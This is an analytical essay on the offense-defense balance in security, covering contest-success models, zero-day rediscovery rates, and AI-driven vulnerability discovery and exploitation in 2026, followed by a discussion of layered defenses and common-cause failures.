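Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens if both sides increase their spending together. The spending ratio needed to win can change as they do. If it stayed fixed at 3 to 1, $6 million would beat $2 million just as $3 million beats $1 million. But half a wall along a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, so a defender who doubles the spending to complete the wall makes it much more than twice as effective.

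To allow for such cases, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a contest success function, which gives the success an attacker can expect for any pair of investments:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*).

Here *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and *S* is a measure of success, such as territory captured. They derive two measures of the balance from these quantities. The first is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that achieves a chosen level of success. The second is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of the two investments, for example when they are equal. Both are higher when attacking is easier, and both can change as *D* grows.

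### Breaking through a front line

Their first model is a ground invasion. The front has *N* points where the attacker might strike, and no more than *M* units of force fit at one point. To break through, the attacker needs more than *B* times as much force at a point as the defender has there. Success is the size of the force that gets through:

E[*S*] = Σ max{0, *aᵢ* − *B* × min(*M*, *D*/*N*)}, with *aᵢ* = max{0, min(*M*, *A* − *M*(*i* − 1))},

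where the sum runs over all *N* points and *aᵢ* is the attacking force at point *i*. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads his forces evenly, while the attacker packs as much force as possible into as few points as possible. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that all the points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive, that the attacker must destroy every defender at a point to get through, and that each side's losses are proportional to the other's force.

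Take their example of ten points, with *B* = 2 and *M* = 1, and give both sides armies of the same size.

| Size of each army | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When each side has an army of 1, the attacker sends everything to one point, where the defender has 0.1. The attacker loses twice that amount and gets 0.8 through. When each side has an army of 5, the defender has 0.5 at every point. The attacker would need to send more than 1 to break through, but only 1 fits at a point. Even an attacking army a hundred times as large would fail, so the defender can rule out every attack of this kind without knowing where it will come.

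Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the 1944 Normandy landings as an attack that exploited thin defenses. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, so the Germans had to spread their troops over many plausible beaches. With much larger forces on both sides, the Germans might have defended all those beaches properly.

### Searching for the same flaws

The second model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. A system has *N* flaws, both sides search for them, and the attacker gets to keep those that the defender misses:

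E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*))/*N*.

One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's and that no new flaws appear during the search.

With ten flaws and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side spends 1 unit, 2.5 if each spends 5, and 0.9 again if each spends 9. To get one zero-day on average, he needs 1.1 units against a defender who spends 1 unit, only 2 against one who spends 5, and 10 (enough to find every flaw) against one who spends 9. If the defender spends more than 9, no amount of effort is enough.

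The asymmetry argument is about the chance of at least one success, so here is a version of the model that gives this chance directly. (It is an illustration, and the numbers are not measurements.) Suppose that there are ten flaws, each side finds each flaw independently with probability *p*, and the attacker wins if he has any flaw that the defender missed. For each flaw, the chance that only the attacker finds it is *p*(1 − *p*), so his chance of winning is

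1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

This is 9% when *p* is 0.01, 61% at 0.1, 94% at 0.5, 61% at 0.9, and 9% at 0.99. When *p* is low, the attacker seldom finds anything. When it is high, he finds nearly everything, but the defender has already fixed nearly all of it.

At every value of *p*, the attacker needs only one missed flaw, so the first two premises of the asymmetry argument are true. But when both sides spend more, the attacker benefits only up to *p* = 0.5, and the defender benefits after that. The fact that an attacker has to succeed only once therefore isn't enough to determine which side gains.

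Reaching the values of *p* that favor defense may take a lot of effort. If searchers keep coming across flaws they have already found, reaching *p* = 0.99 takes 6.6 times as much effort as reaching *p* = 0.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such diminishing returns delay the shift toward defense but don't prevent it.

### When to expect the turn

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

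- A defender who fully covers a point of attack can stop nearly everything there.
- With enough spending, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker can exploit gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

The last condition includes the attacker's need for only one success.

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile. Each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, and a missile that gets through has a 50% chance of hitting the ship. Ten missiles would cause one hit on average, and a hundred would cause ten. The ship would need enough interceptors to fill the airspace to reverse this trend, but that many would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones have a better chance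 of filling the airspace, because they can hover, coordinate, and attack several targets in turn.

The first condition fails when a defender can find gaps but not close them. If guards can watch only three of ten holes in a fence, better maps help the intruder more than they help the guards. With a complete map, he knows about seven holes that nobody is watching.

### More flaws, or a weaker defender

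The defender recovers only if the stock of flaws is limited. When each side finds 99% of the flaws (*p* = 0.99), raising the number of flaws from ten to 1,000 would raise the attacker's chance of winning from 9% to 99.995%. Both sides would have to find 99.99% of the flaws to bring it back below 10%. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, the defender starts to regain ground when each side can find half the stock, which is half a million flaws in a program like the one Ross Anderson imagined. If the stock is unlimited, the defender never reaches that point, and doubling both budgets always doubles the number of zero-days. Under Premise 4, the threat space is too large for any defender to reach it.

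Shared tools can help the defender even when there are many flaws. If both sides use the same program and it always finds the same flaws, the attacker finds nothing that the defender missed. Partial overlap also helps. Suppose there are ten flaws and each side has a 50% chance of finding each one. If the two searches are independent, the attacker has a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed. That chance falls to 40% if, for each flaw, there is an 80% chance that both searches must give the same result and they are independent otherwise.

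The model also assumes equal effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's work to organizations whose defenses lag behind. If such an organization has ten flaws and still finds only 10% of them while attackers improve from finding 10% to 50%, the attackers' chance of winning rises from 61% to 99.7%. But if the defender finds 99% of the flaws, even an attacker who finds all of them has only a 9.6% chance. A defender with far more resources can therefore gain the advantage even if the attacker doesn't spend more.

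Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets each side choose its spending and lets the attacker's AI weaken the defender's. The probability of a breach is

*q* = *q*₀*h*/(*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)),

where *q*₀ is the probability before either side uses AI, *h* is how much AI strengthens the attack, *d* is the defender's investment, and *s* is the quality of the defender's information. *δ* is how effective the defender's AI remains after the attacker has adapted to it.

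For example, if *q*₀ is 20%, *δds* is 3 and the attacker has no AI, the chance of a breach is 6%. If the attacker's AI then doubles *h*, the chance rises to 11%. If the AI also halves *δ*, the chance rises to 17%. The more the defender invests, the more the attacker gains by reducing *δ*, so defensive spending can encourage the attacker to spend more.

Having more systems to defend makes this worse. If the defender spreads the original effort over ten systems that share no information, *δds* drops to 0.3 for each, and each has a 16% chance of being breached even if the attacker doesn't use AI. If a warning from one system is fully useful on all the others, the chance per system stays at 6% however many there are. But an attacker who can try all ten independently still has a 45% chance of getting into at least one. Bono suspects that companies underinvest in sharing warnings and overinvest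 in private defenses, which partly divert attackers to other targets, but has not derived this formally.

### Slow repairs and early attacks

In the ten-flaw model, the defender closes every flaw he finds before the attacker can use it. Two columns of the table show how much the results depend on this assumption. The third column assumes that one in five repairs comes too late. The last column assumes that repairs and attacks are both immediate and that both sides search at the same constant speed, so when both find the same flaw during the period, the attacker can use it only if he finds it first.

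| Share of flaws each side finds (*p*) | Original model | One repair in five is late | First to find a flaw wins it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 9% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 62% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 61% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% | 99.9% |

When repairs come late, the advantage barely shifts as both sides spend more. If the side that finds a flaw first wins it, the advantage never shifts, because each side wins half the races to find flaws and the attacker needs to win only one out of ten. The defender would have to be 99 times as fast as the attacker to reduce the attacker's chance of success to about 10%.

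Garfinkel and Dafoe note that their model has only one round and guess that adding rounds usually wouldn't change the pattern. The last column is a counterexample. Their model fits an attacker who collects flaws for later use, because the defender has time to find the same flaws. It overestimates the defender's chances against an attacker who strikes at once.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the race between attacker and defender week by week. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that uses it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, release it and wait for users to install it. Installation takes nine weeks in the model, and better AI does not shorten it. When both sides use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview instead of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's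 losses fall by only about 4%. If the defender gets Mythos Preview 24 weeks before the attacker, the frequency returns to 0.27.

These results rest on rough guesses, because Landolt and colleagues had a panel of AI personas estimate from benchmarks how often each step would succeed. Scale also explains only part of the effect. By the panel's estimates, switching from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview helps attackers more than defenders, cutting the average time to a working exploit from 39 weeks to 7 but the time to release a patch only from 35 weeks to 10.

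A delay in patching a flaw does more harm if news of the flaw spreads. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats the attackers who know about an unpatched flaw as a growing population. The expected number of attacks stays finite only if this population grows more slowly than defenders discover and patch flaws. In a simplified version, one attacker knows about the flaw at first, the number of attackers grows at rate *g* per week, and defenders patch the flaw at rate *m* per week. The expected exposure is then 1/(*m* − *g*) attacker-weeks. If *m* is 10%, the expected exposure is 20 attacker-weeks when *g* is 5%, 100 when *g* is 9%, and infinite when *g* is 10% or more.

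A defender can also spend money on ending a break-in sooner. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who first commits to a budget for testing and response. Testing helps the defender find flaws before the attacker does, and faster repair shortens the break-ins that succeed. If the defender finds flaws three times as fast as the attacker, the attacker still finds one in four first, and only faster repair limits the harm from those.

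### New flaws

Programmers keep changing their software, which adds new flaws. Suppose ten new flaws replace the old ones every year. Even at *p* = 0.99, the attacker has a new 9% chance of success each year, or 63% over a decade. Both sides would have to reach *p* = 0.999 to keep the ten-year figure below 10%.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) accounts for both new flaws and a limit on how many the defender can repair. The backlog of known flaws grows without end if discoveries that need action exceed repair capacity on average. Suppose a company has 10,000 hidden flaws and can repair 100 a month. It finds 0.5% of the hidden flaws each month, or 50, and repairs them all. A new AI tool then makes the search four times as fast, so the company finds 200 in the first month and leaves 100 unrepaired.

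If no new flaws appear, the backlog stops growing after about three years, when only 5,000 hidden flaws are left and the tool finds 100 a month, as many as the company can repair. But if programmers add 150 flaws a month, the number of hidden flaws settles at 7,500, where the tool finds 150 a month, and the backlog grows by 50 every month. A slower search would leave more flaws hidden but would eventually also find 150 a month. In the long run, the backlog keeps growing only if the company adds flaws faster than it can repair them, and faster searching alone can't stop that growth.

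Faghani also simulated attacks that spread through networks with a few highly connected hubs. According to the paper's abstract, separating systems from each other can work better than faster repair in such networks. But faster repair did better in the reported results for one of them, where the risk score was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity and 0.83 with links between systems weakened by 60%. Doing both gave a score of 0.62, only slightly lower than doubling repair capacity alone.

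A defender who eventually fixes every flaw may still never be free of flaws. If a new flaw appears every month and each takes three months to fix, about three are always open.

AI could increase or reduce the number of flaws in products. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to produce more products to defend, and more complex ones, but also to help people design less vulnerable products.

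### Whether the balance has changed before

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) found little evidence that new technology upsets the balance. The share of the world's population that died in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed no clear long-term trend, even though armies went from swords to airstrikes. Computing became about ten million times cheaper after the 1970s, but hackers did not gain control of the internet. The cost of reading a human genome fell a millionfold, and biological attacks did not noticeably increase. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. Invaders must hold the land they conquer, and hackers must protect their own computers, so a technology that favors attack or defense doesn't necessarily favor one side.

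In a comment on the post, Ben Stewart replied that deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance because they have many other causes. He gave castles, cannons, machine guns and tanks as examples of technology that greatly favored either attack or defense. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* adds that strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. Deaths can also stay level because defenders spend money to prevent them. For example, long-range rifles made it much easier to kill a president, so presidents now travel in armored cars.

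*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States control about 30% of the world's land, and no four groups controlled anything close to that 100,000 years ago. The essay also argues that the long-term trend may not matter to those who lose, since even a temporary advantage can be enough to conquer a people or cause extinction. It points out that the deadliest wars have become deadlier since 1600, though a commenter replied that this may be because wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5% of the country's population but hardly affected the global death rate.

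These replies refute the claim that war deaths show a stable balance, but they don't show that the balance will shift toward attack. Tabarrok's explanation is weakest for the threats that matter most to the asymmetry argument. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend. Gwern, also a commenter, added that countries have had little reason to build bombs designed to make large areas uninhabitable, so the fact that none were built in the past doesn't show that they are impossible.

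In biology, too, defenders may be unable to cover every point, however much they spend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. Chris Said, commenting on Tabarrok's post, imagined attackers who can easily create hundreds of new viruses. He doubted that people would want to take hundreds of vaccines, even if defenders could make one for each virus, and the immune system limits how much a single broad vaccine can do.

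## Whether searching for software flaws uses them up

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, defenders start to gain ground once each side can find half the flaws in a system. They can reach that point only if finding and fixing flaws leaves noticeably fewer of them. Security specialists have argued about whether it does for over twenty years, and AI tools produced much more evidence in 2026.

### Sparse and dense flaws

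Flaws are sparse if a program has so few that repairs noticeably reduce the number left, and dense if it has so many that repairs make no noticeable difference. Suppose all of a program's flaws are equally easy to find, a defender finds and fixes 50 of them, and an attacker has secretly found one. If the program started with 200 flaws, there is a 25% chance that the defender's 50 include the attacker's. If it started with a million, the chance is 0.005%.

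If flaws are sparse, two searchers should therefore often find the same one. The same amount of searching should also turn up fewer flaws as they are removed, a quarter fewer once 50 of the 200 are gone. If flaws are dense, neither should happen.

The first test can mislead when some flaws are much easier to find than others. Two searchers may keep finding the same few easy flaws while thousands of hard ones go unnoticed, so flaws can seem rarer than they are. The test can also make flaws seem more common than they are, because two people who search different parts of a program may never find the same flaw even if the program has very few.

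### Whether discoveries slow down

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004), the security engineer Eric Rescorla looked for a slowdown. If a program starts with *N* flaws and searchers have the same small chance *b* of finding any given flaw in each unit of time, they find flaws at a rate of

*Nbe*^(−*bt*)

after time *t*. With 200 flaws and *b* = 10% a year, the rate starts at 20 a year and falls to about 12 after five years.

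Rescorla took his data from a US government index of known flaws. He tracked four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 with 111 flaws and Solaris 2.5.1 with 106, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they entered the software. Among those introduced from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a significant decline. He concluded that the rate of discovery might be constant, which would mean the supply of flaws was effectively endless.

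This is weak evidence that flaws are dense, because the samples were too small to detect a slow decline. For Solaris, the best-fitting curve fell by half about every eight years, but the margin of error was large enough that the true rate might not have been falling. Rescorla also counted flaws found per quarter, not per hour of searching, so an increase in searchers could have hidden a drop in the number of flaws left to find.

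Rescorla used the question to ask whether researchers should report the flaws they find. Publishing a fix tells attackers about the flaw, and they can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Let *C*pub be the cost of those attacks and *C*priv the extra cost if attackers discover the flaw first and use it in secret. If *p* is the chance that attackers would ever find an unreported flaw, reporting it lowers the expected cost only if

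*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If public attacks cost $10 million and secret ones $2 million, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if *p* is above 83%. When flaws are dense, *p* is tiny, so reporting does more harm than good.

Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, disagreed. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, he found that the supply of flaws was running down in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security. In 2006, with more data, he and Stuart Schechter found that the decline started later and was slower than he first estimated. He also concluded in his dissertation that the rate was falling.

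### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Ablon and Bogart (2017) measured rediscovery directly in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studying more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. After a year, outsiders had typically discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the flaws in the collection. An exploit stayed useful for 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

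In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted how often different people reported the same flaw to a software maker. In their first version, they relied on labels in Chrome's database that marked some reports as duplicates. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After they checked the records by hand, their duplicate rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points.

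| Study | Flaws | Share that someone else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ozment | Microsoft bulletins, 2002–2004 | just under 8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private collection, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, 2009–2017 | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
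| Herr and colleagues | Android, 2016–2017 | 21.9% |

The rates differ partly because they measure different things. People who sell exploits to governments may look for different kinds of flaws and use different methods than people who report bugs. The rates also depend heavily on the length of the period, as the three rows for the private collection show. Repairs lower the number of rediscoveries, because nobody can rediscover a flaw in a version where it has been fixed. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

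Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the private collection is small and perhaps unusual, and that it shows how often secret flaws become public, not how often rival spies find them. The rate at which flaws become public is still the right measure of depletion, because it shows how often public searching removes a flaw that an attacker could be holding. If all flaws were equally easy to find, a rate of 5.76% would mean that public searchers found about 6% of the supply in a year, far less than the half that defenders need. The 5.76% is a median over years that varied widely, and it may understate the usual losses, since a quarter of the exploits lasted less than about 18 months.

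Ablon and Bogart accept that a low rate fits two explanations. Flaws may be dense, or they may be so hard to find that few people ever look in the right place. In the second case, a much better searcher could still use them up.

### Estimating what is left

A searcher can estimate how much is left from the pattern of repeats. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking German codes in the Second World War. In the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next find is new is about

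*f*₁/*n*,

where *n* is the number of finds so far, including repeats, and *f*₁ is the number of flaws found exactly once.

Suppose a company has received 200 reports. They describe 110 flaws that one person reported, 30 that two people reported, and 10 that three people reported. The chance that the next report describes a new flaw is about 110/200, or 55%. This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has a 110/200 chance of describing a flaw that no other report describes, and the next report should have about the same chance.

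The estimate gives the chance of finding something new, not the number of flaws left. A 1% chance could come from ten flaws that each have a 0.1% chance of turning up next, or from 10,000 flaws with a 0.0001% chance each. The statistician Anne Chao derived a rough minimum for the number of unseen flaws, *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number found exactly twice. In the example this is 110²/60, or about 202, so the company has probably found less than half of the flaws.

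In 2018 Marcel Böhme, a specialist in software testing, applied the Good-Turing estimate to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it fail. If five kinds of behavior have each occurred exactly once in 10 million inputs, the chance that the next input produces a new kind is about 1 in 2 million. The chance that it exposes a new flaw is no higher, if every new flaw counts as a new kind of behavior.

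The usual estimates of remaining risk assume that the tool keeps choosing its inputs in the same way. Most modern fuzzers save inputs that reach new parts of a program and make variations on them, so the chance of hitting a deep flaw grows during the search. Böhme and two colleagues showed in 2021 that the estimates are then much too low. To reach a chosen level of risk, an engineer might have to run the test many times longer than they suggest. A completely new method causes a bigger problem, because it may easily find flaws that the old one would almost never reach.

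### Firefox in 2026

Firefox went through such a change in 2026. Its maker, Mozilla, had fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs in every month of 2025, according to a chart reproduced by Simon Willison. That steady rate could easily have suggested that searchers were slowly using up the supply of bugs.

Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks in early 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. An early version of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview then found 271 more flaws, which Mozilla fixed in a single release in April. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in total that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025.

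Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* lists 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the published bugs was 15 years old and another was 20, so people and fuzzers had long missed them. The models could also run test cases to check whether a suspected bug was real. Without this step, the reports that software makers received from AI tools had mostly been plausible but false, and such reports take much more work to investigate than to produce.

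SecurityWeek noted that bug totals like this one can include bugs in code that attackers can't exploit. Mozilla rates bugs by how a program crashes, without building an attack to see whether one is possible, and says a single serious bug usually isn't enough to take over the browser. Even so, the April total is far too large for a change in counting methods to explain.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* took this as a sign that defenders could win. Mozilla argued that attackers had benefited because expert humans could find bugs that machines could not, and an attacker can spend months looking for one bug. If machines can find both kinds, each discovery takes little effort and defenders can find every bug. Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug Mythos Preview had found, and concluded that "the defects are finite".

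Any single version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but that number could be very large, and by late 2026 there was little sign that searchers were running out of flaws to find. Mozilla wrote in May that it had not found them all. In July, Firefox 153 fixed several high-impact flaws reported by outsiders, according to Mozilla's (2026) security advisory. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

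The two searches used different models, and the code changed between them, so the drop from 271 flaws to 81 may not mean that Firefox is running out of them. The number of GPT-6 Cyber's finds that Mozilla already knew about would be more informative. If the model found 800 known flaws along with the 81 new ones, Firefox is probably close to running out of flaws that such models can find, but not if it found only 5 known ones. The number of fixes listed per release is no substitute, because one entry can cover many bugs. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, counted 167 security patches in October's Firefox 159, but Mozilla's public list for April grouped 316 bugs into three entries.

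The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen a number of cases in which an AI tool found a bug and a different researcher then found it independently, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Such repeat discoveries would be expected if flaws were sparse, at least among those that current tools find easily, but nobody has published a rate to compare with those from 2017.

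Other software makers have had similar increases. Google released 3,686 security fixes for desktop Chrome between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Chrome's 1 December update fixed another 229 flaws, 21 of them critical (PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws* (2026)). Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and nearly 1,100 in November, up from a monthly average of around 100 the year before, as Hackaday reports. If the supply of flaws were close to running out, searches should be finding fewer by now, unless the tools are improving fast enough to hide the decline.

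### From a fix to an attack

Finding a flaw uses it up only when someone fixes it and users install the fix. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, which began in February and produced most of its fixes in April. Many open-source projects have small teams and few security staff, as Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that when organizations can't fix the flaws they discover, AI mostly makes them aware of problems faster.

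A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. In the private collection that Ablon and Bogart studied, writing a working exploit for a known flaw took a median of 22 days. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and modify, could write such exploits before fixes reached users. The model had access to changes to Firefox's code that were public but not yet in the released browser. It built a working attack on all six Firefox releases from mid-September to late October, in 12 to 48 hours each and for about $1,000, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). It failed against Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on the attempt.

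OpenAI has reported a larger experiment on Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Its AI reproduced 1,724 flaws and turned 948 of them into working attacks for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per attack, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). These attacks give someone with limited access to a machine full control of it. OpenAI was reporting on its own AI, whereas Epoch AI tested a model it had not built.

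Real attacks have increased much less than these experiments might suggest. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is about two-thirds more per month. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month doubled to 10,740, and attackers exploited only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. The researchers suggest that most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that were already public, perhaps because AI helps attackers study the fixes. In one case, an AI tool found a flaw in remote-access software, and attackers were exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure.

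NDTV reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed attacks on 283 flaws by November, up from 245 in all of 2025. Both counts include only attacks that somebody noticed, and evidence often appears months later. Even so, the surge in discovered flaws had probably not yet caused a comparable surge in attacks.

### Fixed code, new code and old devices

The argument that searching uses up flaws is strongest for code that stays the same and has a well-funded owner. New code can add flaws, but the owner can check it before release. Mozilla plans to have its AI tools examine every change to Firefox as programmers submit it, which would stop many new flaws from reaching attackers. Rewriting code in a safer language, as Google has done for parts of Android, would remove some classes of flaw. But Mozilla also sees a risk that AI will write code too complex for people to understand, and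 that the bugs in it will grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

Epoch AI's test gives some support to both sides. GLM 5.3 had to find an unpublished flaw to escape from the part of Firefox that confines web pages. It apparently found the same one in each of the six releases, and Mozilla then fixed it. This suggests that such flaws are sparse, since the model may have had few others within its reach. But the test came half a year after Mozilla's big search for exactly this kind of escape. Either Mozilla missed a flaw in April that a freely available model could find, or a new one appeared within months of the search.

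In India, about 41% of web traffic from Windows computers in September came from Windows 10, and about one in five Android devices online ran Android 12 or older, according to NDTV. Microsoft now sends Windows 10 fixes only to users who sign up for extended updates, and Google no longer sends its critical system fixes to those versions of Android. If a device never gets another update, finding its flaws does not remove them. Attackers may learn about these flaws from the fixes that software makers publish for newer versions, and the flaws will stay open on the old device for as long as anyone uses it.

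AI changes the numbers in Rescorla's comparison. It makes attackers more likely to find an unreported flaw by themselves, which strengthens the case for reporting and fixing it. If *p* is close to 100%, reporting is worthwhile whenever secret attacks would do any extra harm. But AI also makes published flaws easier to attack, which raises *C*pub for everyone who updates late or never. Defenders of a browser that updates itself within days can reasonably hope to deplete the flaws that current tools can find, but defenders of old phones and abandoned servers can't, however good the search becomes, unless they replace the devices or keep attackers from reaching them.

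## Layered defense when an attack must pass every step

Premise 2 says that safety requires that no workable threat exists. How hard that is depends on how many steps a threat must complete before it does harm. A burglar who finds an open window still has to avoid the alarm, slip past the guard, open the strongroom and get away. His plan works only if every step succeeds (a universal claim), so the owner needs just one safeguard to work (an existential claim).

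### The intruder's dilemma

Richard Bejtlich described this reversal in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), writing that the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start a response. An intruder who spreads to more computers leaves more traces, so someone is more likely to notice a big break-in than a small one.

Bianco (2021) argues in *Five Lies and a Truth* that the old saying about attackers and defenders applies only to the point of entry. He says attackers have to get the entire attack right, while defenders need to detect it only once. A flaw that nobody else knows about gives the attacker a foothold, but defenders may recognize what he does next. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth* adds that even Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, used only four such flaws, so an attacker is very unlikely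 to have one for every step.

The reversal applies to each attack separately. The defender still needs every possible attack to fail at some layer, so Premise 2 remains a universal claim. But it is more likely to be true, because fewer attacks can work when each must pass several safeguards.

The reversal also assumes that the harm comes late, that somebody sees at least one of the earlier steps, and that defenders respond in time. Magonia concedes that some attacks steal passwords as soon as they run. Bejtlich says detection depends on how much of the network the security team can see, which the team often can't control because other people own the computers.

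### Multiplying the layers

Safeguards that aren't especially good individually can together stop nearly all attacks. If five safeguards each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, an attack passes all five with probability 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000.

Repeated attempts reduce this advantage. The chance that at least one of 10,000 attacks gets through is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 9.5%.

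With 100,000 attacks, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. A sixth independent layer would lower it to 9.5%, so each new layer offsets a tenfold increase in attacks.

This calculation assumes that an attacker who fails at any layer has to start over. If he can keep his progress and retry the layer he failed, he needs an average of ten tries per layer, or 50 in total, instead of 100,000 complete attempts. This is like opening five simple padlocks one after another, rather than a five-digit combination lock that opens only when all the digits are right.

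Alarms restore much of the lost protection. If each failed try has a 50% chance of getting the intruder thrown out, he has an 18% chance of passing any one layer before he is caught, and about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing all five. A reader commenting on Securosis' *Force Attacker Perfection* recommends also replacing the row of barriers with a "mesh" of safeguards that must all fail at the same moment, just as the digits of the combination lock must all be right at once.

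### Failures with a common cause

In a common-cause failure, one event or weakness defeats several safeguards at once. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all five layers share. The chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds is then 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, compared with 0.1% if the layers were independent. Adding more layers with the same weakness wouldn't help, because 1% of attacks would still pass them all.

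Testing the layers one at a time would not reveal this problem. If the other 99% of attacks have a 9.1% chance of passing each layer, each layer still stops 90% of attacks overall. But attacks now pass all five layers about a thousand times as often. Defenders have to test the layers together to notice the difference. By the rule of three, they would need about 300,000 tests of the whole system, with no attack getting through, to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 attacks succeed.

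In practice, layers of defense often share a power supply, a building, a supplier or a mistaken assumption. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the connection to the power grid, and the tsunami that followed disabled almost all the backup generators. Another generator in the same place would probably have failed too.

An earlier disaster can also remove a safeguard that would normally prevent the next one. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, the 1977 collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife. Airports normally keep taxiing planes off runways in use for takeoff. But a terrorist attack on another airport had diverted so many planes to Tenerife that they blocked the usual taxiing route.

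Layers can fail together even if they share nothing, because some attackers are better than others. Suppose a system has five layers, and 90% of attackers are amateurs with a 5% chance of passing each one, while 10% are experts with a 55% chance. Each layer on its own would stop 90% of attacks on average. An expert has a 5% chance of passing all five, so about 1 in 200 attacks succeeds. That is 500 times the rate you would get by multiplying together the five layers' average pass rates of 10%.

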